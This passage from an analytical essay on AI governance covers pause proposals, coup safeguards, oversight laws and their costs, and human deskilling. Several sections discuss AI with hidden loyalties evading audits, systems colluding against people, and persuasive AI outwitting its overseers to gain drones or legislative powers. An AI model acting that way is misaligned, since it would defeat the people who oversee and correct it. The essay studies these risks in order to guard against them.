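Amodei considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He would have American companies slow down only as much as their lead allows, and protect that lead with controls on chip exports. He estimates that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If it were nine months and American companies slowed to half China's speed, China would catch up after 18 months, and the slowdown would have added nine months for safety work. Amodei hopes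 for an extra year or two. To get that without losing the lead, he would need China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacked chips.

Aguirre thinks China could have its own reasons to agree, since a superintelligence that escaped control would also end the Communist Party's rule. Under his plan, the United States would pause first and warn that it might resume if others didn't follow. He points out that no army has created cloned soldiers, although it is probably possible. But he admits that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record, and armies show far more interest in AI than in clones.

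Waiting also means that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay held up treatments that would have saved a million people. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI could prevent every death, a reduction of more than 0.75 percentage points would be enough. This calculation leaves out how good or bad it would be to live under a machine that rules people and keeps them healthy, which Luck and Sparrow would judge very differently.

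The delay also has to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the models' alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong.

### The power of an enforcer

An agency that could switch off the world's most advanced chips would be extremely powerful. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects the biggest companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection, but a newcomer would face the rules as soon as it caught up.

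Aguirre concedes that his scheme looks a lot like nationalising computing power, though he considers that safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI itself. He would let the agency see how much computation a company used but not its data or models, and he would open the monitoring software to inspection. Permission to run a system could also require signatures from several governors. If three of five governors had to sign, someone who controlled one or two couldn't license a secret project, though three governors working together could.

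But his plan would begin with the US executive branch asking companies to stop large training runs on national security grounds. Davidson and his co-authors worry that heads of state could use AI to escape the limits on their power. A president who decided which companies could train AI could favour loyal ones. Until other countries held some of the keys, American courts and Congress would be the main protection against that.

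## Preparing laws and institutions

Governments may never limit what companies build, or may do it too late. People would then need laws and institutions that let them keep making the final decisions while very capable AI did much of the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from the same institute as the report on AI-enabled coups, explains why some of these preparations have to be made before superintelligence arrives. Some people who expect superintelligence think they can all wait. They reason that a superintelligence with good aims will design better institutions than anyone could today, and that no institution will help against one with bad aims.

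### What can't wait for a superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the years since 1925 happening ten times faster. In that version, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People and institutions wouldn't speed up nearly as much as technology. A superintelligence could draft a treaty in seconds, but governments would still have to trust one another enough to sign it. If negotiations still took five years, fifty years' worth of new technology would arrive in the meantime.

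Some dangers would also come before a superintelligence could help with them. Someone could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to arrive before the risk of an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI to take power with the help of people who already had some. Whoever seized the country would then control the wiser system that was supposed to restrain them when it was eventually built.

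Other opportunities disappear once people know who is winning. Rivals in a race to superintelligence can both gain by agreeing in advance to share resources, but after the race the winner has no reason to offer a share. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of winning and controlling everything afterwards, and its rival offers a binding deal that guarantees it 20 per cent of the world's resources whoever wins. Suppose also that four times as many resources are worth only twice as much to each side. If controlling everything is worth 1, the guarantee is worth 0.45 to the country, while the gamble is worth 0.2. The rival gains too, since a guaranteed 80 per cent is worth 0.89 to it and an 80 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.8.

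The leader gains much less from this deal than the laggard, so it may not pursue it. The American lead that Amodei describes could already have made American leaders less interested. The winner would also have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging.

Their less demanding suggestions are more convincing. AI improves in small steps, so there may never be an obvious moment to declare an emergency. They propose agreeing on one in advance, such as the point where AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research in August 2026 suggests that governments would need to settle the definition soon.

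They also want civil servants who handle sensitive work to have access to the best AI, which many currently can't use. That would keep governments from depending on whoever does have it. It would also make ministries more reliant on AI, so it would be wise for their staff to practice working without it regularly.

### Four responses to a gradual loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues have proposed remedies for gradual disempowerment, though they say frankly that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

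They would begin by measuring it. They would add a separate share for AI to national accounts, which already divide income between labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions come mainly from AI systems, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. In politics, they suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand it.

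From January 2027, Californian employers who give notice of a mass layoff caused by automation will have to list the jobs affected, the tasks they are automating and the type of technology, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The state will publish summaries, which will be better than guesswork but will miss jobs that employers stop advertising.

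Nobody knows at what threshold AI decision-making becomes dangerous, or whether a country where AI makes 30 per cent of major corporate decisions is still safe. Complicated laws alone are weak evidence of rule by AI, because tax codes were baffling long before AI. A company can also report that a manager made a decision when she only signed off on the AI's.

Governments could also limit AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, keeping AI out of certain fields, or restricting its ownership of assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps". Companies gain more by evading limits that cost them more, and countries that adopt strict limits alone may fall behind.

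Restricting ownership also conflicts with letting some AI systems hold property, make contracts and sue people, an idea MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously. A system that can pursue its aims legally has less reason to seize power. But these rights would also give it power that would be hard to take back, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. Giving AI systems votes would be worse, because one vote per copy would favour whichever system copied itself fastest. Property rights might help keep the peace if AI systems have aims of their own. Otherwise, people would gain nothing by giving up influence, unless the systems' welfare matters in its own right, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might.

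Kulveit and colleagues also suggest strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for individual citizens. A woman who has no time to read 4,000 pages of draft regulations could have her delegate find the clause that affects her pension and object to it. But she might be unable to tell whether the delegate had argued well, which was Danaher's worry about personal algorithms. More direct democracy isn't a complete answer either, because if AI-made culture changed what voters wanted, a government that followed them closely would change too.

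The last response Kulveit and colleagues propose is to align whole social systems, which they call "ecosystem alignment". The employer who received 5,000 chatbot-written applications shows why this might be necessary, since every program did what its owner asked. Somebody would have to design rules for how these programs interact, as well as improve each one. At present this is a research agenda, and they say there is no compelling picture of a society where highly capable AI is everywhere and people still have real influence.

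### Keeping AI from serving one person

The safeguards against coups are more specific, because it's clearer what they have to prevent. The Forethought report recommends that government AI follow the law and refuse to serve partisan interests. It also recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders would have to pass through several officials. Developers could put these rules in a "model spec", a document describing how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. Governments and suppliers could also write them into contracts.

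An instruction to obey the law is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when both sides say the law supports them. Davidson and his co-authors tentatively suggest a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons never fire on their own country's citizens within its borders. Human soldiers would have to deal with any uprising by people, and they could still refuse.

A system with a secret loyalty might appear to follow every rule, so auditors would have to look for hidden aims. In an experiment the report cites, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors therefore need to see how a company made its model as well as what the model says. Companies can make tampering harder by giving different teams control of different stages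 and recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal any later change to the file.

Armies could also buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of selling a system with a secret loyalty. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps only if no single supplier's systems could carry out a coup alone. And if all three companies used the same AI to build their products, one hidden loyalty could end up in all of them.

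Forethought also proposes sharing access to advanced AI. The public would get its strategic advice where possible. Otherwise, access would go to all the main political parties, auditors and many of the developer's employees. People defending critical systems would get its hacking abilities first. Weapons research would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it.

A leader determined to seize power could remove some of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors still expect the safeguards to help, partly because many plotters are opportunists who wouldn't try without an easy chance. They add that a government can't change a supplier's contract on its own. But it can look for a supplier with looser terms, so contracts offer limited protection unless all the leading companies insist on similar terms or a law requires them.

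### The laws so far

The European Union has the broadest rule on human oversight. Under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. If a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as a face, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

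These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay covers AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

Overseers should also stay aware of their tendency to trust AI too much, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). It's much harder for an inspector to check that an overseer would notice a reason to press a stop button than to check that the button works. This matters because overseers can follow wrong suggestions, as the radiologists did. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people treat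 human oversight as a "panacea".

California's new law is narrower. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which from 1 July 2027 will forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system when they dismiss or discipline someone. Employers that rely primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision and must tell the worker that they relied on the system. State officials and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025 as too sweeping, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). That bill also covered hiring and promotion, which the new law leaves out.

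The law's effect will depend largely on how courts interpret two parts of it. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". The law also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that the software used. Suppose a warehouse scanner fails to record a fifth of a worker's parcels, and the software recommends dismissing him for being slow. A manager who checks the scanner's log will see the same low count. She would have to watch him work, or count the parcels, to discover the mistake.

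California Governor Gavin Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The law's value will depend on whether AI developers have to take part and what happens when one does badly.

New York City's experience with audits is discouraging. Since 2023 it has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. When Lucas Wright of Cornell University and his colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. Many of the others may have been exempt, because the rule applies only to software that plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. California's wording, "primarily relies," could create the same problem.

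The national agreement is weaker still. On 29 September 2026, six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that makes them responsible for the safety of their own AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that it is supposed to be "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

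### What oversight costs

Laws on oversight often don't specify how many people it would take. If an official needs ten minutes to check a decision properly, an office that makes 1,000 decisions a month needs about 167 hours of checking, or roughly one full-time official. An office that makes 100,000 decisions a month needs about a hundred officials.

The cost of checking each case doesn't fall as the office grows. At $30 an hour, ten minutes of an official's time costs $5. If the software makes each decision for ten cents, having an official check every decision makes the whole process about fifty times as expensive. An office with a tight budget will be tempted to cut each check from ten minutes to one, which would let it employ 90 fewer officials without changing the formal procedure.

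Better software also makes checking harder because mistakes become rare. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, an official who checks 48 cases a day will come across a mistake about once a month. It's hard to stay alert for that long, and a manager may doubt that the checks are worth paying for.

Offices can save work by checking a random sample, hearing appeals, or reserving certain decisions for people. The table is for a hypothetical office that makes 100,000 decisions a month, of which 1 per cent are wrong. Half the people with wrong decisions appeal, as do 1 per cent of everyone else, and each appeal or reserved decision takes an hour.

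| Method | Cases people examine | Officials needed | Mistakes they could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Check a random 2 per cent | 2,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Hear appeals | 1,490 | 9 | 500 |
| Reserve the gravest 1 per cent for people | 1,000 | 6 | 10, but the most serious ones |

Sampling lets the office estimate how well the software works without reviewing every case. If reviewers found 20 mistakes in 2,000 cases, the true error rate would probably be between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent. But 980 people would still have wrong decisions. A sample can also miss a small group entirely. If the software mishandles the 50 applicants who have an unusual kind of pension, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of them will be in the sample. Reviewers should decide each case before they see the software's answer, or they may just agree with it.

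Reviewing appeals is a better use of officials' time than checking cases at random, since about a third of the appeals in this example are justified, while only 1 per cent of a random sample would contain mistakes. But appeals work only if people know that software was involved, understand why they lost and can afford to challenge the decision. They also miss mistakes in people's favour, because nobody appeals against those. Robodebt also shows that winning individual appeals isn't enough, so an office should have to recheck every similar case when one appeal exposes a general fault.

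Fixed limits suit decisions where a mistake would be terrible or hard to undo, such as taking a child from its parents. Another new Californian law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. AI can still advise, so the doctor must do more than repeat its recommendations. A limit is easiest to enforce when the person forms a view before seeing the software's advice.

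The office would need about 17 officials instead of a hundred if it combined sampling, appeals and reserved decisions. This would be affordable, and for ordinary government work it would probably protect people better than a hundred officials routinely approving decisions. People would have the final say over the system's rules and the cases that reached them, but most decisions would take effect without anyone looking at them.

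### Income and ownership

Some proposals would protect people's income, because people who can't pay their rent are in a poor position to challenge anyone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues progressively to redistribute the money and subsidise human work in important sectors. A government could also buy shares in AI companies for its citizens.

Taxing capital income and owning capital through a public fund can produce the same income but distribute power differently. In the earlier example, where output rose to 1,000 and capital received 900 of it, a 20 per cent tax on capital income would raise 180. A public fund that owned a fifth of all capital would also receive 180. Either way, workers' income would rise from 100 to 280. But a government can cut a tax-funded payment in its next budget, while shares bring votes in the companies as well as dividends.

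A public fund depends on continued political support. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money. If a government also voted its fund's shares, it would gain more power over companies without giving citizens any.

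Giving people their own shares would avoid that, but they might sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Shares that people can't sell would be safer, though less useful to someone who needs money now. Waiting to buy the shares could also make them more expensive. A fifth of companies worth $5 trillion costs $1 trillion, but the same stake would cost $10 trillion if their value rose tenfold.

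Dividends wouldn't restore the influence workers have when they can strike. A subsidised job wouldn't either, if a machine could take over as soon as the worker refused to work. A government could deliberately keep some work dependent on people, for example in power stations, courts and the army, and accept the extra cost as insurance. AI researchers still have this kind of influence today. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to do this before AI could replace them.

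### If the system could outwit its overseers

Most of these measures depend on people recognising bad decisions. A system much more capable than its overseers could defend a wrong decision with arguments that no official or appeal judge could fault. Sampling would still find ordinary mistakes, especially if the office chose the sample after the system had decided, but not mistakes that no reviewer could recognise.

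Audits would fail for a similar reason. Forethought warns that if one AI project got far ahead, outsiders wouldn't know its methods for hiding a loyalty. The project's own AI would probably have to do the audit, and it might share the same loyalty. That is a reason not to merge the leading companies into a single national project, even though a merger could reduce the pressure to race. Several suppliers could check one another's systems for longer, if they stayed about equally capable and their systems didn't cooperate against people the way OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

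Rules in a model spec would last only if training had really given the system the goal of following them. Taxes and shares would depend on enforcement by courts, which a system that controlled the police could ignore.

Limits on what a system can physically do would be more reliable, because people can check them without understanding the system's reasoning. An officer can count how many drones a system controls. Engineers can run a power station by hand for a week to prove that they still know how. A legislature could also make every delegation of power to AI expire after, say, five years, so that decisions would return to people unless legislators voted to renew the delegation.

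Even with these limits, a very persuasive system might talk an officer into connecting more drones or a legislature into renewing its powers. The safest time to set such limits is while people can still judge the arguments against them. For the most dangerous powers, such as command of an army, the law could require two votes with an election in between. That would give people who distrusted the system's arguments time to organise, and the system could not gain command by winning over a single parliament.

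## Preparing citizens through education and practice

A legal right to overrule an AI system does little good if the people who hold it can't tell when the system is wrong, or no longer object to its decisions. Postman thought laws could help against technopoly, but he ended his book with advice for individuals and a plan for schools. Researchers have since begun to measure whether people keep their skills when AI does part of the work.

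### Postman's resistance fighter

Postman admits in his last chapter that, like most critics, he has more problems to offer than solutions. He advises each person to become a "loving resistance fighter". "Loving" means staying attached to the stories and symbols that once made the United States a source of hope to other people. His example is the Chinese students who built a model of the Statue of Liberty in Tiananmen Square in 1989. In his view, technopoly offers people little to live for beyond efficiency and consumption, so someone with an older purpose has a standard to judge it by.

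The resistance consists of habits. Some keep people from automatically trusting technical authorities. Resistance fighters ignore an opinion poll unless they know what it asked and why. They don't accept calculation as a substitute for judgement, let social science overrule common sense, or confuse information with understanding. Someone with these habits would ask who wrote the rule if a clerk said that the computer had decided. Other habits preserve rival sources of authority, such as old people, family loyalty and religion. Postman wants people to keep enough distance from any technology that it "always appears somewhat strange, never inevitable, never natural".

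Postman's school curriculum would teach everyone to keep a critical distance from technology. It would tell the story of how people gained their knowledge, a theme he takes from Jacob Bronowski's *The Ascent of Man*.

| Subject | What pupils would learn | How Postman hoped it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Every subject, taught as history | What people once believed, and why they changed their minds | Pupils see current knowledge as a stage and not a finished product |
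| Philosophy of science | What a theory is, and how scientists find errors | They stop confusing science with technology |
| Semantics, the study of meaning | How to find the assumptions behind a statement | They question the terms of a test or a poll |
| Art and literature of the past | Works that the popular media seldom offer | They learn standards other than those of the present |
| History of technology | How inventions change the way people live and think | They can discuss where technology is taking them |
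| Comparative religion | How different peoples have looked for meaning | They meet purposes other than efficiency |

The history of technology is the subject most relevant to AI. Postman wanted pupils to compare eyeglasses with gene-splicing, because both let people reject the limits of the bodies they were born with. A class today could ask who decided that England's exam algorithm should make each school's results resemble its past ones, and what the alternatives were.

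Postman had "no illusion" that such a curriculum could stop technopoly, and hoped only that it would start a serious conversation. Horning complains in *The postman always rings twice* that Postman's diagnoses offer the comfort of "yelling at clouds" instead of guidance on the power of technology companies. That is a little unfair, since Postman supplied a list of habits and a timetable, but a legislature could not learn from either what to do about a company. The curriculum is also slow. A child who starts school at six in 2027 will turn 18 in 2039, after many of the forecast dates for AGI.

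### Whether experts keep their skills

Postman's suspicion of numbers makes skill loss harder to study. A doctor who started finding growths in six fewer patients per hundred probably wouldn't notice without keeping count.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported a fall of that size. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

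Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was no better than before it arrived.

There are several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busy doctors might have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this gap important. The detection rate also fell much more among the five female doctors,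 from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, than among the 14 men, whose drop from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent was small enough to be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

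| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups. The results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and any harm may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it.

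The Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Their last phase also came well over a year after their first, so ordinary experience gained in between could have hidden some harm. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it reassuring.

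Skill loss among experienced doctors is therefore plausible but far from established. A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal. According to the technology news site The Decoder, experts want doctors to practise regularly without AI and hospitals to monitor their performance. But the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their examinations without AI. If their skills did decline, this practice didn't prevent it, and monitoring may matter more because it would tell doctors they were getting worse.

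### Whether beginners acquire skills at all

Experts can at least start from skills they learned before AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes learners who let AI do their practice for them from learners who use it for hints and explanations. Both can hand in equally good work, and the difference appears only when they work without AI.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high-school mathematics, which Yao summarises. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got grades 48 per cent higher in practice, but 17 per cent lower in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. The design of the software made a large difference, which supports Feenberg's view that people should have a say in that design. However, the experiment covered a few lessons, so we can't infer from it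 what happens to students who use AI for years.

Studies of adults are similarly mixed. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who used AI while learning a new software library scored lower on a quiz about it, on average. Those who asked the AI for explanations still learned, but they chose to work that way and may already have been more diligent. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave some patent lawyers AI for three months, then set a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than senior colleagues who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied call centre workers who had an AI assistant. When it broke down, the workers still handled chats faster than they had before getting it, so they had apparently learned from it.

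Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users who hadn't reached either of two elite competitions that ban AI, those with stronger signs improved slightly less, by about 6 per cent of the average gain. Among recent entrants who had reached the university competition, a bigger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better team scores. If there were no real link, a result at least that strong would still appear by chance about one time in 18. The signs are also ambiguous, since talented programmers solve problems at the first attempt too.

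Yao's explanation is that exams taken without AI select the people who used AI to learn. If so, governments could take the fairly cheap precaution of requiring such an exam for anyone whose job is to check an AI system.

An institution could lose a skill without any person losing it, if new staff never practice that skill without AI. Suppose people work in a tax office for 30 years, equal numbers retire each year, and everyone hired after AI arrives learns the job only with its help. After ten years, a third of the staff will never have chosen an audit by themselves, and after 30 years, this will be true of all of them. Surgical robots have already caused a milder version of this problem. They put the senior surgeon in control at a console, which left trainees with less to do, and some had to find other ways to learn.

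### Communities that choose together

Someone who wants to avoid a technology may find it too hard to do so alone. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found in 2023 that American students who used TikTok wanted nearly $60 on average to give it up for four weeks while other students kept it. Yet many wished TikTok didn't exist, and on average the students would have paid nearly $30 to have everyone, themselves included, give it up.

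The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America, deal with this problem by deciding together. Each church district has roughly 20 to 40 families and its own version of the *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules. Baptised members meet twice a year, before communion, to affirm the rules, and a serious disagreement can delay communion. They ask what a technology would do to the community, and they often allow limited use of it. In most districts members may ride in a car but not own one, because car owners could easily live, work and make friends far from their neighbours. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the church banned telephones from homes around 1910 but later allowed families to share one in an outdoor booth.

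Amish limits on technology are evidence against Ellul's claim that the efficient method always wins, but they depend on conditions that few other communities meet. Members share a purpose and know one another, so they can agree on what a technology is for and see who is breaking the rules. They join as adults, and a baptised member who persistently breaks the rules may be shunned, which acts as the penalty in the game with two rivals. Shunning can be very hard on someone whose family and work are inside the community. Most Amish children also leave school after eighth grade, which makes it harder to start again elsewhere.

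The Amish also depend on outsiders. They hire neighbours to drive them and use modern hospitals, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court upheld their right to end schooling early. An army they don't serve in protects them, so they can fall behind in technology without being conquered and escape much of the military competition that Dafoe describes. A country that refused useful technology couldn't count on the same protection.

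Other parents have copied the method on a small scale. In the American "Wait Until 8th" campaign, families pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect once ten families in the same school and grade have signed, so no family has to refuse alone. A similar pledge among hospitals or insurers could let them keep trained staff without losing business to one another, though competition law might prevent it.

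### Ten rules for the digital world

A group of European academics and professionals has tried to write rules that anyone could follow without joining a community. Spiekermann-Hoff, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of 10*, used the biblical Ten Commandments as a model because they are short, easy to remember and open to interpretation. In outline, the rules are:

1. Don't treat digital technology as an end in itself.
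2. Don't attribute humanity to machines.
3. Make room for time offline and for meeting people in person.
4. Respect people's social and democratic abilities.
5. Don't destroy nature for technological progress.
6. Don't treat people as mere data.
7. Don't deprive yourself or others of human potential.
8. Don't deny that technology has limits.
9. Don't use technology to undermine other people's freedom.
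10. Prevent concentrations of power, and make sure people can take part.

Each rule comes with examples for ordinary users and for professionals. Under the seventh rule, people should make the first creative proposal and let AI improve it. This resembles having officials decide a case before they see the software's answer, and it would keep people somewhat in practice. Under the ninth, engineers should avoid building robots that physically restrict people and that nobody can override. Under the tenth, they should support open, modular systems that people can control. The ninth and tenth rules are the closest to the tests for direct rule.

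Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues call their list of rules a modest proposal and ask whether it covers the right issues or would suit every culture. Its openness to interpretation is also a weakness, since a company could claim to respect human potential while automating nearly everything. They offer no evidence that people who learn the rules behave differently. They also suggest that people who promote the idea of superintelligence have fallen in love with their own creations. Some probably have, but dismissing the idea for that reason could leave a country unprepared if superintelligence proved possible.

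### What habits could do about direct rule

Rule in the general sense depends partly on what people trust and want, so personal habits can weaken it directly. For example, a parent who doesn't mistake test scores for education is a little less subject to it, even if their child's school still makes that mistake.

Direct rule depends much more on people's positions. If the tax inspector spends half an hour on each file, she finishes 16 in an eight-hour day, while a colleague who spends forty seconds on each finishes 720. The inspector has the habits that Postman wanted, but a manager who counts files will think she is 45 times slower. Her habits can preserve a human decision only if the office gives her the time and doesn't punish her for using it.

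Teaching officials and soldiers to question orders helps only while people are still needed to carry them out. Removing an AI system takes people who can do its work, such as running a power station by hand, and limiting phone use at home doesn't teach those skills. A few thousand engineers, officials and judges who can work without AI would probably do more to make removal possible than millions of careful users. They need funding and legal protection, which voters are more likely to support if they think keeping the final say with humans is worth paying for.

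Education might also help people resist an AI system's arguments for more power. But AI has already outperformed debate champions, and few pupils will argue as well as those champions. Voters could instead rule out permanent powers for AI in advance, as most Amish districts rule out owning cars, but they would then also reject any that were in their interest.
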